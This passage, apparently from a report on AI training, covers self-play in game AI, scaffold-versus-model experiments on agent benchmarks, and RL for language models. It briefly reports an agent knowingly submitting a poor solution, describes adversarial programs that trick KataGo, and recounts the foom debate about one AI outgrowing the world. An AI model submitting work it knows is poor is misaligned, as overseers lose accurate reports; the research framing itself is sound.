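In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random weights in 2017 and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network receives a position and outputs a probability for each move, plus a value between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win).
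2. A tree search uses the network to look ahead and produces better move probabilities.
3. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing moves by search, until the rules determine a winner.
4. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its value towards the actual result.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

Each search consists of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the positions explored so far, always taking the move with the highest score:

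score = *Q* + *k* × *P* × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions the move has led to, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of earlier visits and *k* is a constant. The search tries moves that the network rates highly early on, but keeps trying them only if they lead to good positions. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. At the end, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability.

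For each position, training reduces the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term is the squared difference between the result *z* (+1 or −1) and the network's value *v*. The second is summed over all moves and shrinks as the network's probabilities *p* approach the search's probabilities *π*. The third is a small penalty on large weights *θ*, scaled by *c* = 0.0001, that makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

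Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a value of 0.2, which means a slight advantage. After 16 simulations, nine have gone through A with an average value of 0.1, six through B with an average of 0.3, and one through C with a value of −0.4. If *k* is 1, the scores are:

- A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 4/10 = 0.34
- B: 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/7 = 0.47
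- C: −0.4 + 0.1 × 4/2 = −0.20

The next simulation therefore follows B. Suppose B keeps looking better and the final visit counts are 320, 1,200 and 80. The search's probabilities are then 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The program plays B and eventually wins, so *z* is 1.

The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the probability term is −(0.20 ln 0.6 + 0.75 ln 0.3 + 0.05 ln 0.1) = 1.12. If a training step moves the network's probabilities to 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 and its value to 0.3, the two terms fall to 0.49 and 0.92. The next search from a similar position will start with a higher probability for B and can use the time saved to look further ahead. One win is weak evidence about one move, so each real training step averages over 2,048 positions.

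The network thus learns to immediately produce an answer that originally took 1,600 simulations. Cotton-Barratt's proposed cycle of reflection and retraining for language models has the same structure.

Search remained important after training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the final AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The bare network was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo of 2015. The search resembles a scaffold in that it improved the play of an already trained network. AlphaGo Zero needed both self-play training and search, although it is usually used as an example for the RL side of the debate.

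### From AlphaGo to AlphaStar

In the original AlphaGo, one network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through RL, and a second learned to predict who would win. This system beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A similar but larger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human players. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. This is a very direct comparison of imitation and self-play, at least in Go. The self-taught program found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came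 to prefer some that nobody had known. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once.

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and the four chips often mentioned in descriptions of it were used only to play matches after training. During training it played 4.9 million practice games. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 150 moves a game, these would take about nine years to play one after another, so more than a thousand must have been running at once.

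AlphaZero used nearly the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports that it lost only six of 1,000 chess games to Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, while examining a thousandth as many positions per second. It also won 91% of its games against the leading shogi program and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. According to the preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL in games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. Only the method was general, however, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game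 and the chess network could not play Go.

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules of the game to determine which moves were legal, where each one led and when the game was over. MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 program, learned to predict the consequences of moves instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a record across 57 Atari video games. The Atari games have no opponent, so MuZero learned them by trial and error without self-play. In Go, it kept improving when its searches ran up to 100 times longer than in training, but in Atari the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, presumably because its predictions were less accurate. MuZero still had to practise in the real games, and its main Atari training used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years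 of play at normal speed.

Dota 2 is much messier than a board game. Two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, and each side sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game without search or records of human games. It practised against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

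OpenAI Five had plenty of other human help. Its designers rewarded it for collecting resources and the like as well as for winning, wrote the rules for buying items by hand, and limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters. They also changed the system more than 20 times during ten months of training. When they trained a new copy with the final design, it took two months and a fifth of the computation, and won over 98% of its games against the original. Most of the original run's computation therefore went into finding a design that worked.

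StarCraft II was the game where self-play alone failed. Players build an economy and an army at the same time, choosing from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a player that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, so it learns to avoid them. It would have to take thousands of correct steps in a row by chance to discover that aircraft can be better.

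DeepMind's AlphaStar overcame this with human data. It first learned to imitate recorded games, and during RL it received rewards for following strategies that people had used and penalties for straying too far from human play. In a simplified test, an agent that used human data in all these ways scored 1,540 Elo. Without human data, it scored 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. The test limited the amount of practice, so it doesn't rule out that an agent without human data could succeed with far more. An agent trained only by imitation scored 936, which suggests that human data got the agent to a reasonable level and RL then improved it much further.

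AlphaStar also needed a varied set of opponents. In StarCraft, strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, so an agent that plays only its latest self may keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind trained a league in which some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. In a simplified test, plain self-play scored almost as high as the mixed method AlphaStar used, but its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixed method.

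| System | Human games? | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016 version) | Yes | Several months; used 48 chips to play | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | No | 3 days, 4.9 million games; used 4 chips to play | 100–0 against the 2016 AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | No | 40 days, 29 million games | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |
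| AlphaZero, chess | No | 9 hours on about 5,000 chips | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| MuZero | No | 1 million training steps per game | Level with AlphaZero; Atari record |
| OpenAI Five | No | 10 months, with up to 1,536 graphics processors updating the weights | 2–0 against the Dota 2 world champions |
| AlphaStar | Yes | 44 days, 32 chips for each of 12 agents | Above 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players |

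### Why these games suited self-play

Self-play achieved superhuman skill with a fairly simple method, but it depended on features of the games. In chess and Go, the rules are known exactly, so a program can calculate the position that follows any move. The program trains on the real game rather than an approximation of it, and can play as fast as the hardware allows. Losing a game has no consequence beyond the computation used.

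These games also have a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero learned from a single number at the end of each game, which recorded whether it had won, so nobody had to judge how well it had played. But a game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps, which makes it hard to tell which steps affected the result. The extra rewards helped with this, and Berner and colleagues considered them important for successful training.

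The last advantage of self-play is that it provides an opponent of matching strength. A model learns little through RL from problems it always fails or always solves, but a player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time at every level, from random moves to superhuman play.

Berner and colleagues guessed that their approach would work in any zero-sum contest between two teams that developers can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Many games meet these conditions, but little paid work does. Programming has fast simulators and usable tests but no natural opponent, so developers have to invent one, such as the bug-planting model in the library example. Running a hospital offers no fast simulator, usable tests or natural opponent. This is why attempts to recreate these advantages for language models, including AlphaProof with its proof checker, have concentrated on mathematics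 and code.

As researchers moved to games more like the real world, they again relied on human help, first through hand-made rewards in Dota 2 and then through human examples in StarCraft. Two games are too few to establish a trend, and neither system used AlphaZero's kind of search. Still, AlphaStar is evidence against expecting an agent to learn everything from scratch, particularly because Silver, who favours that approach, was one of its lead researchers.

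### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Real systems trained by self-play turned out to be highly exploitable, even though a player that exploits its own mistakes might be expected to learn to stop making them. Mathematicians can prove that idealised versions of the method converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trained in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using only games against that copy. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see its weights.

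The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A simple rule about passing stopped this attack completely. A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before the capture.

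This "cyclic" adversary was trained with 14% as much computation as KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million, which can take more than an hour a move. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose.

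KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training against the updated KataGo, it won again, taking 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair:

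- **More practice on known attacks.** A new adversary still won 56% of games against KataGo's version of May 2024, even with 65,536 positions searched a move. Another adversary found a different weakness in the version of December 2023, which it tricked into giving away two stones for no reason.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. An attacker trained afresh with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move.
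- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way. Cyclic attacks beat that too.

The third result makes the network's design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that evaluates positions the same way never exposes the shared mistake. A human beginner can learn to avoid the trap from one explanation, whereas KataGo trained on many examples without learning the general idea.

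These attacks require a fixed copy of the target and a lot of computation, and repairs and deeper search both made KataGo harder to beat. More variety in training might help, as it did for AlphaStar, although DeepMind's public test did not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly to find weaknesses. But Go was supposed to be the easy case, because it has few legal moves and the training process is built around competition. A high win rate against ordinary opponents is evidently a poor guide to worst-case performance, which matters more for an agent that runs a power grid than for one that plays Go.

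### The 2017 dispute over sudden progress

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older argument about how suddenly general AI might arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the economist Robin Hanson had disagreed for years over whether one AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". MIRI collected their exchanges in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

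Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017) that the result supported his side. As he understood Hanson, the slow accumulation of knowledge and specialised parts across an economy would prevent any one system from leaping ahead. But AlphaGo Zero came from a single laboratory, used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and was both simpler and stronger than its predecessor. Computer Go had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he thought progress in Go should not have looked like this if general abilities had to come slowly and from many suppliers.

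Hanson replied that the dispute was about one system outgrowing the whole world across roughly all the tasks in an economy. He said that computer science already had many simple tools that outperformed humans at something, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Useful software combines many such tools, he argued, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the combination. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool, so he thought it could not be much evidence either way. One critic answered that this tool had replaced a complicated combination of parts, which Hanson's view made unlikely. Another participant said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex.

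Hanson was right that rapid progress in Go was weak evidence that AI would progress as rapidly in everything else. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training were also less impressive than they looked, because they followed years of research and used a great deal of hardware. But his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress has held up poorly, as has his expectation that broad ability would require a complicated assembly of parts. Language models acquired broad ability from one simple training objective, which supports Yudkowsky on that point. However, they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while AlphaGo Zero did without this kind of inherited knowledge.

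## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

AlphaGo Zero played far worse without search, even with the same weights. Since 2023, researchers have run the same kind of test on language models by keeping the weights fixed, varying the software around them and measuring how much the score changes. Some find no measurable difference, while others find gaps of more than 40 percentage points. These results differ mostly because the studies used different models and tasks, and because some measured accuracy and others measured cost.

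### The agents of 2023

AutoGPT, released in March 2023, prompted GPT-4 to split a user's goal into subtasks, work on them with web searches and files, and choose what to do next. It often repeated searches, drifted from the goal or kept planning without producing anything, and the user paid for every call. GPT-4 could do many of the individual steps but struggled with tasks that required so many of them.

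Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

*P* = *r*ⁿ.

This formula gives the earlier success rates for 100 steps, 37% at 99% reliability and 90% at 99.9%. It also gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time, ln 0.5 / ln *r*, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Either a better model or a scaffold that catches mistakes can achieve this.

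The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents notice some of their own mistakes and one misunderstanding can cause many others. But it helps explain how AutoGPT could look impressive in a short demonstration and still fail at most of what people wanted from it.

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Christiano and Habryka discussed, used its scaffold to get much better results from GPT-4 without changing the model. The scaffold had GPT-4 propose goals that suited the agent's progress, kept a library of programs that had worked, and used a separate GPT-4 call to check whether the agent had reached each goal. When the Voyager paper's experiments removed these parts one at a time, the agent found 93% fewer kinds of item with random goals instead of GPT-4's, and 73% fewer without the check. Without the library, its progress levelled off in the later stages.

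For comparison, using the older GPT-3.5 to write the code cut the number of items by about 82%, so in this game choosing goals well mattered more than using a newer generation of model. An adaptation of AutoGPT, also running GPT-4, needed about 15 times as many rounds of prompting to make its first wooden tool. Minecraft suits this kind of scaffold unusually well, though, because the agent's inventory clearly shows whether it has made a pickaxe.

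Also in 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues put gains from scaffolds and similar techniques on a common scale. If a model trained with computation *C* and given a scaffold scores as well as a model trained with computation *C*′ and no scaffold, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. According to a summary by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, some techniques improved scores as much as 10 to 100 times more pretraining computation would. LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining computation. Each figure applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured, and the scale excludes the computation used to run the system, which is considerable for a scaffold that tries many branches.

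### Accuracy with recent models

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, expected some readers to distrust its time horizons because it uses simple, general scaffolds. Anthropic's coding scaffold, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, have had far more engineering work than METR's. So METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model advises before every action, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

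METR repeatedly resampled its results to test whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

The commercial scaffolds were built for work with a person, which seems to hurt them a little when agents work unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help when no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, realised that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's result is good evidence that the extra refinement of commercial scaffolds adds little in unattended work. All four scaffolds provide a loop and tools, so the result is not evidence that a model could do without a scaffold.

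*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a very different result. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and calculate. Starace planned to test three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions, three times each, and registered the predictions in advance. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

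Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Anthropic's weakest model to 3 for its strongest. But on the harder questions, the strongest model had the largest gap of the three, at 28 points. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on those questions, so the pattern may be specific to Anthropic's models.

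The 28-point figure needs caution. It leaves out runs that hit a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Opus gained about as much from each of the other two scaffolds, which shared the same tools, so the tools may explain part of the gain. Every model also ran with reasoning switched off. Reasoning models have learned to plan in their chain of thought, so a scaffold that makes them write a plan may partly restore an ability the experiment removed.

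In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose three models for their similar strength and ran them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries and no checks. The fullest scaffold compressed the history, checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal scaffold to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 points for two models and 13 for the third. Within any scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

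These gains may be partly due to a weak baseline. With a limit of 50 steps, GPT-5.4 solved 55% of the tasks in the minimal scaffold and 63.5% in the fullest one. According to a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, the same model solved 78.2% of the whole benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code. The comparison suggests that a good simple scaffold already provides much of the fullest one's gain, although the 100 tasks may be harder than the benchmark's average.

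In the newest large experiment, the choice of scaffold had very little effect on accuracy for the two stronger models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with downloadable weights on 642 programming tasks. Each model ran in mini-SWE-agent, which offers a single command-line tool, and in two scaffolds with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could hardly have raised their scores.

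*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) describes a Qwen model that solved almost the same number of programming problems in each of two scaffolds, but the problems it solved differed substantially. A company that ran the model in both scaffolds and could recognise the correct answers would solve more problems than with either scaffold alone.

### Cost

Scaffolds affect token use more consistently than accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and most of those differences could be due to chance. Yet Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the Goose scaffold and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many.

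OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so the difference must come mostly from how many tokens each turn used or how the scaffolds counted tokens. Counting may explain part of it, because Vats and Golev relied on each scaffold's own count and Goose reports only a total. The differences were much smaller across the three scaffolds in the experiment by Dan and colleagues. Kimi K3's highest token count per solved task was twice its lowest, and GLM-5.3 used nearly the same number in all three.

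Gundlach and colleagues analysed accuracy and price together, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models and runs many of them in more than one scaffold. The leaderboard typically pairs a general scaffold with one built for a particular benchmark, such as reproducing scientific papers or answering GAIA questions. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. The price of running AI at a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold reduction is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

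Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after allowing for the benchmark and the price of a run, the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than the language model did. Because this compares systems at equal price, the result reflects money that scaffolds save as well as extra tasks they solve. Nearly every comparison is with the same general scaffold, and if that one is weak, the others will look better than they are. The researchers warn that the specialised scaffolds may also fit their own benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

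The effect of a scaffold often depended on the model. On GAIA, switching to a specialised scaffold made some models cheaper to run and more accurate, and others more expensive, less accurate or both. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, however, a scaffold that let models debug their own code helped all of them.

### Small models

With very small models, the scaffold can determine whether the agent produces anything at all. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five scaffolds with four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. Each of the 18 tasks required the agent to create files, which a program scored from 0 to 1. At every model size, the best scaffold scored between 0.56 and 0.82 higher than the worst.

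In one run, the smallest model tried to list the contents of a folder with a command that did not work on that computer, and its scaffold returned the error message. The model then issued the listing command 274 times, all but one identical, until its context window was full. In another scaffold, the same model also began repeating a command. That scaffold blocked the command and cleared most of the history, and the model then finished the task with a score of 0.786.

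When Wang and Huang switched off the main rule for blocking repeated commands, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41. One run per task is too few for a precise estimate, because repeating a run changed the score by 0.37 on average. But on eight of the 18 tasks, the agent created a required file only with the rule on, and the reverse never happened.

They developed the winning scaffold themselves, so a comparison by someone else would be more convincing. However, their experiment undermined their own theory of why the scaffold works. They had built it around checks that stop the model from declaring a task finished too early, but removing those checks made no statistically clear difference at any size.

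Somewhat larger models can be just as sensitive to the scaffold. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three lightweight coding models in six scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to Wang and Huang, a single model's success rate varied by up to 44 points, and the ranking of the scaffolds changed from one model to another.

### Why the results seem to clash

| Experiment | Models | Difference in accuracy between scaffolds | Difference in cost |
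|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Two leading models | Not significant | Not compared |
| Starace | Five, with reasoning off | Up to 28 points | ReAct used two to three times as many tool calls on harder questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three of similar strength | 8.5 to 13 points | Not compared |
| Dan and colleagues | Three with downloadable weights | 0.9 to 7.5 points | Up to twice the tokens |
| Vats and Golev | Two coding models | 0 to 8 points | Up to about 40 times the tokens |
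| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 | Most specialised scaffolds help | Up to about 100 times the price |
| Wang and Huang | Four very small models | 0.56 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Not the main measure |

Some of these results are compatible. Two scaffolds can solve the same number of problems at very different prices, so METR can find no difference in time horizon while Gundlach and colleagues find an enormous difference in price. METR also compared general scaffolds with commercial coding scaffolds, neither of which had been fitted to METR's tasks, whereas the largest savings Gundlach and colleagues found came from scaffolds fitted to a single benchmark.

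The choice of models explains another apparent contradiction. Zhang and colleagues found that scaffolds caused almost eight times as much variance in scores as models did. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found nearly the opposite in public results from SWE-bench Verified. He treated each task as an exam question and each agent as a candidate, so that

log-odds of success = (model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the pair) − difficulty of the task.

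Most of the public results can't be used to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. From the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap enough, Bulut estimated that the model accounts for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model accounted for 88% and the scaffold for 8%.

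These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. If the models in Bulut's data were so similar that their variance was only 0.25, the scaffold's share would rise from 14% to 60% with the same scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues chose similar models on purpose, whereas Bulut's data include agents that solved anywhere from almost none to 79% of the tasks.

Dan and colleagues find that the task explains 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeds, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest is variation between individual runs, which Bulut's percentages leave out. The model still explains about nine times as much of the variance as the scaffold, close to the ratios that Bulut found. So the choice of scaffold matters a great deal to a company deciding between this month's leading models, but over several years of progress it has mattered much less than improvement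 in the models.

### Do better models need simpler scaffolds?

If training is decisive, elaborate scaffolds should become less useful as models improve, and on SWE-bench Verified they have. Guo and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% across six scaffolds, a range of 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a far more elaborate system. Those are only two scaffolds, but including the 80.9% that Anthropic reported with its own scaffold still gives a range of just 4.1 points.

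Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in *Beyond the Model*, which compared the same two scaffolds across models. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with its successor. Gaps shrink as scores approach 100%, but that does not explain all of the change. The odds of success (successes per failure) were 77% higher with OpenHands than with mini-SWE-agent for the older model, and 28% higher for the newer one.

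Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, comparing mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode. On bug fixing, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The pattern was less regular with the DeepSeek models. OpenCode helped the weakest one little and those in the middle more, but was only 0.6 points ahead with the strongest.

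But when the task was to rebuild a program from scratch by studying how the original behaves, only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode. The best Qwen model scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code.

The reliability formula suggests why both patterns can occur. Suppose a scaffold catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten:

| Mistakes per step | Success over 100 steps | With the scaffold's check | Gain |
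|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 0% | 37% | 37 points |
| 1% | 37% | 90% | 54 points |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The gain first rises and then falls as the model improves. On a task of 1,000 steps, the best of these models succeeds 37% of the time without the check and 90% with it, so the gain is again 54 points. On this account, better models make a scaffold unnecessary for a given kind of task, and people then move on to longer tasks where it helps again.

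Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 support this view. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its public leaderboard with results from at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 13.6 points, and the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model from 2026, was 20.8 points. Since anyone can enter the leaderboard and tune a scaffold to its tasks, these gaps probably overstate how much a scaffold would help on new tasks.

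The controlled evidence also has a weakness, because both experiments in which the strongest models gained most, by Starace and by Hu and colleagues, ran the models with reasoning switched off. This cannot fully explain the gains, since those in the experiment by Hu and colleagues shrank on bug fixing, where reasoning was also off. But it could still make the scaffolds look more useful than they would be to a model that can reason before it acts.

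A useful scaffold can also be simple. Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on rebuilding programs. With the best Qwen model, proper tools for handling files raised the score by 4.6 points, and helpers with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's, raised it by 5.9. General helpers for design, coding and testing lowered the score, and compressing the history lowered it by 4.9. In an example that Zhang and colleagues cite, the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to two, and the success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

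The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the claim, that a strong model now does about as well in a plain loop as in an elaborate scaffold on bug fixing and similar tasks. On longer and less familiar work, well-chosen tools and checks still raise scores by several points, but extra scaffolding can lower them.

### What a fixed model cannot reveal

All these experiments measure *S*(*w*, new *h*) − *S*(*w*, old *h*), the change in score when the harness changes while the weights stay fixed. They start with a finished model, which its developer may already have trained in one of the scaffolds under test. That earlier training can matter a great deal. In the Polar experiment, further training helped one model far more in another company's scaffold than in its developer's own. A scaffold may also score badly because its design is poor or because the model has never seen its commands.

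Some combinations of model and scaffold fail before they test any ability. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), the small model Seed-Coder-8B made 1,000 attempts in OpenHands and 1,000 in Qwen Code, and every one ended in a software error. The paper treats those results as unmeasurable. Counting them as zeros on a leaderboard would have made the scaffold's effect look enormous.

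Models do not always perform best in their own developer's scaffold. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues analysed, and they speculate that Anthropic trains the two together. But METR found no advantage for Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 got its lowest score in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got its lowest in Google's own scaffold. The rival scaffolds may have been tuned to the benchmark, however.

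Prior training also makes the shrinking gains on bug fixing hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained recent models specifically on tasks like those in SWE-bench. If so, the models learned in training to reproduce a bug and run the tests, and no longer need a scaffold to tell them to. That would fit Habryka's prediction that developers would rely on end-to-end training and simple scaffolds. But larger or better pretraining could have produced the same result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test one base model before and after reinforcement learning, each time in both a simple and an elaborate scaffold.

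## Experiments on reinforcement learning for language models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for one base model before and after reinforcement learning (RL), with hardly any scaffold beyond a short prompt. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI had reported a similar jump with its o1 model four months earlier but had said little about the training. RL has been central to language models ever since, and researchers still disagree about what it adds.

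### How the training works

DeepSeek used RL with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in detail. The model answers each question several times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. In the library example, which also used GRPO, two of eight attempts succeeded, and each success scored about +1.7. If only one had succeeded, it would have scored +2.65, because GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer. If seven had succeeded, the single failure would have scored −2.65.

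One lucky answer could distort the model, so the method also limits each update. For every token in answer *i*, with score *A*ᵢ, training tries to maximise

min(*ρA*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ) − *β* × (distance from a reference model).

Here *ρ* is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and "clip" keeps *ρ* between the two limits. If *ε* is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a right answer by more than 20% adds nothing to the objective until the model writes new answers. The last term, scaled by *β*, discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

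Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek's model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The rewards depended only on the final result and the format, so they did not restrict how the model reasoned.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and o1

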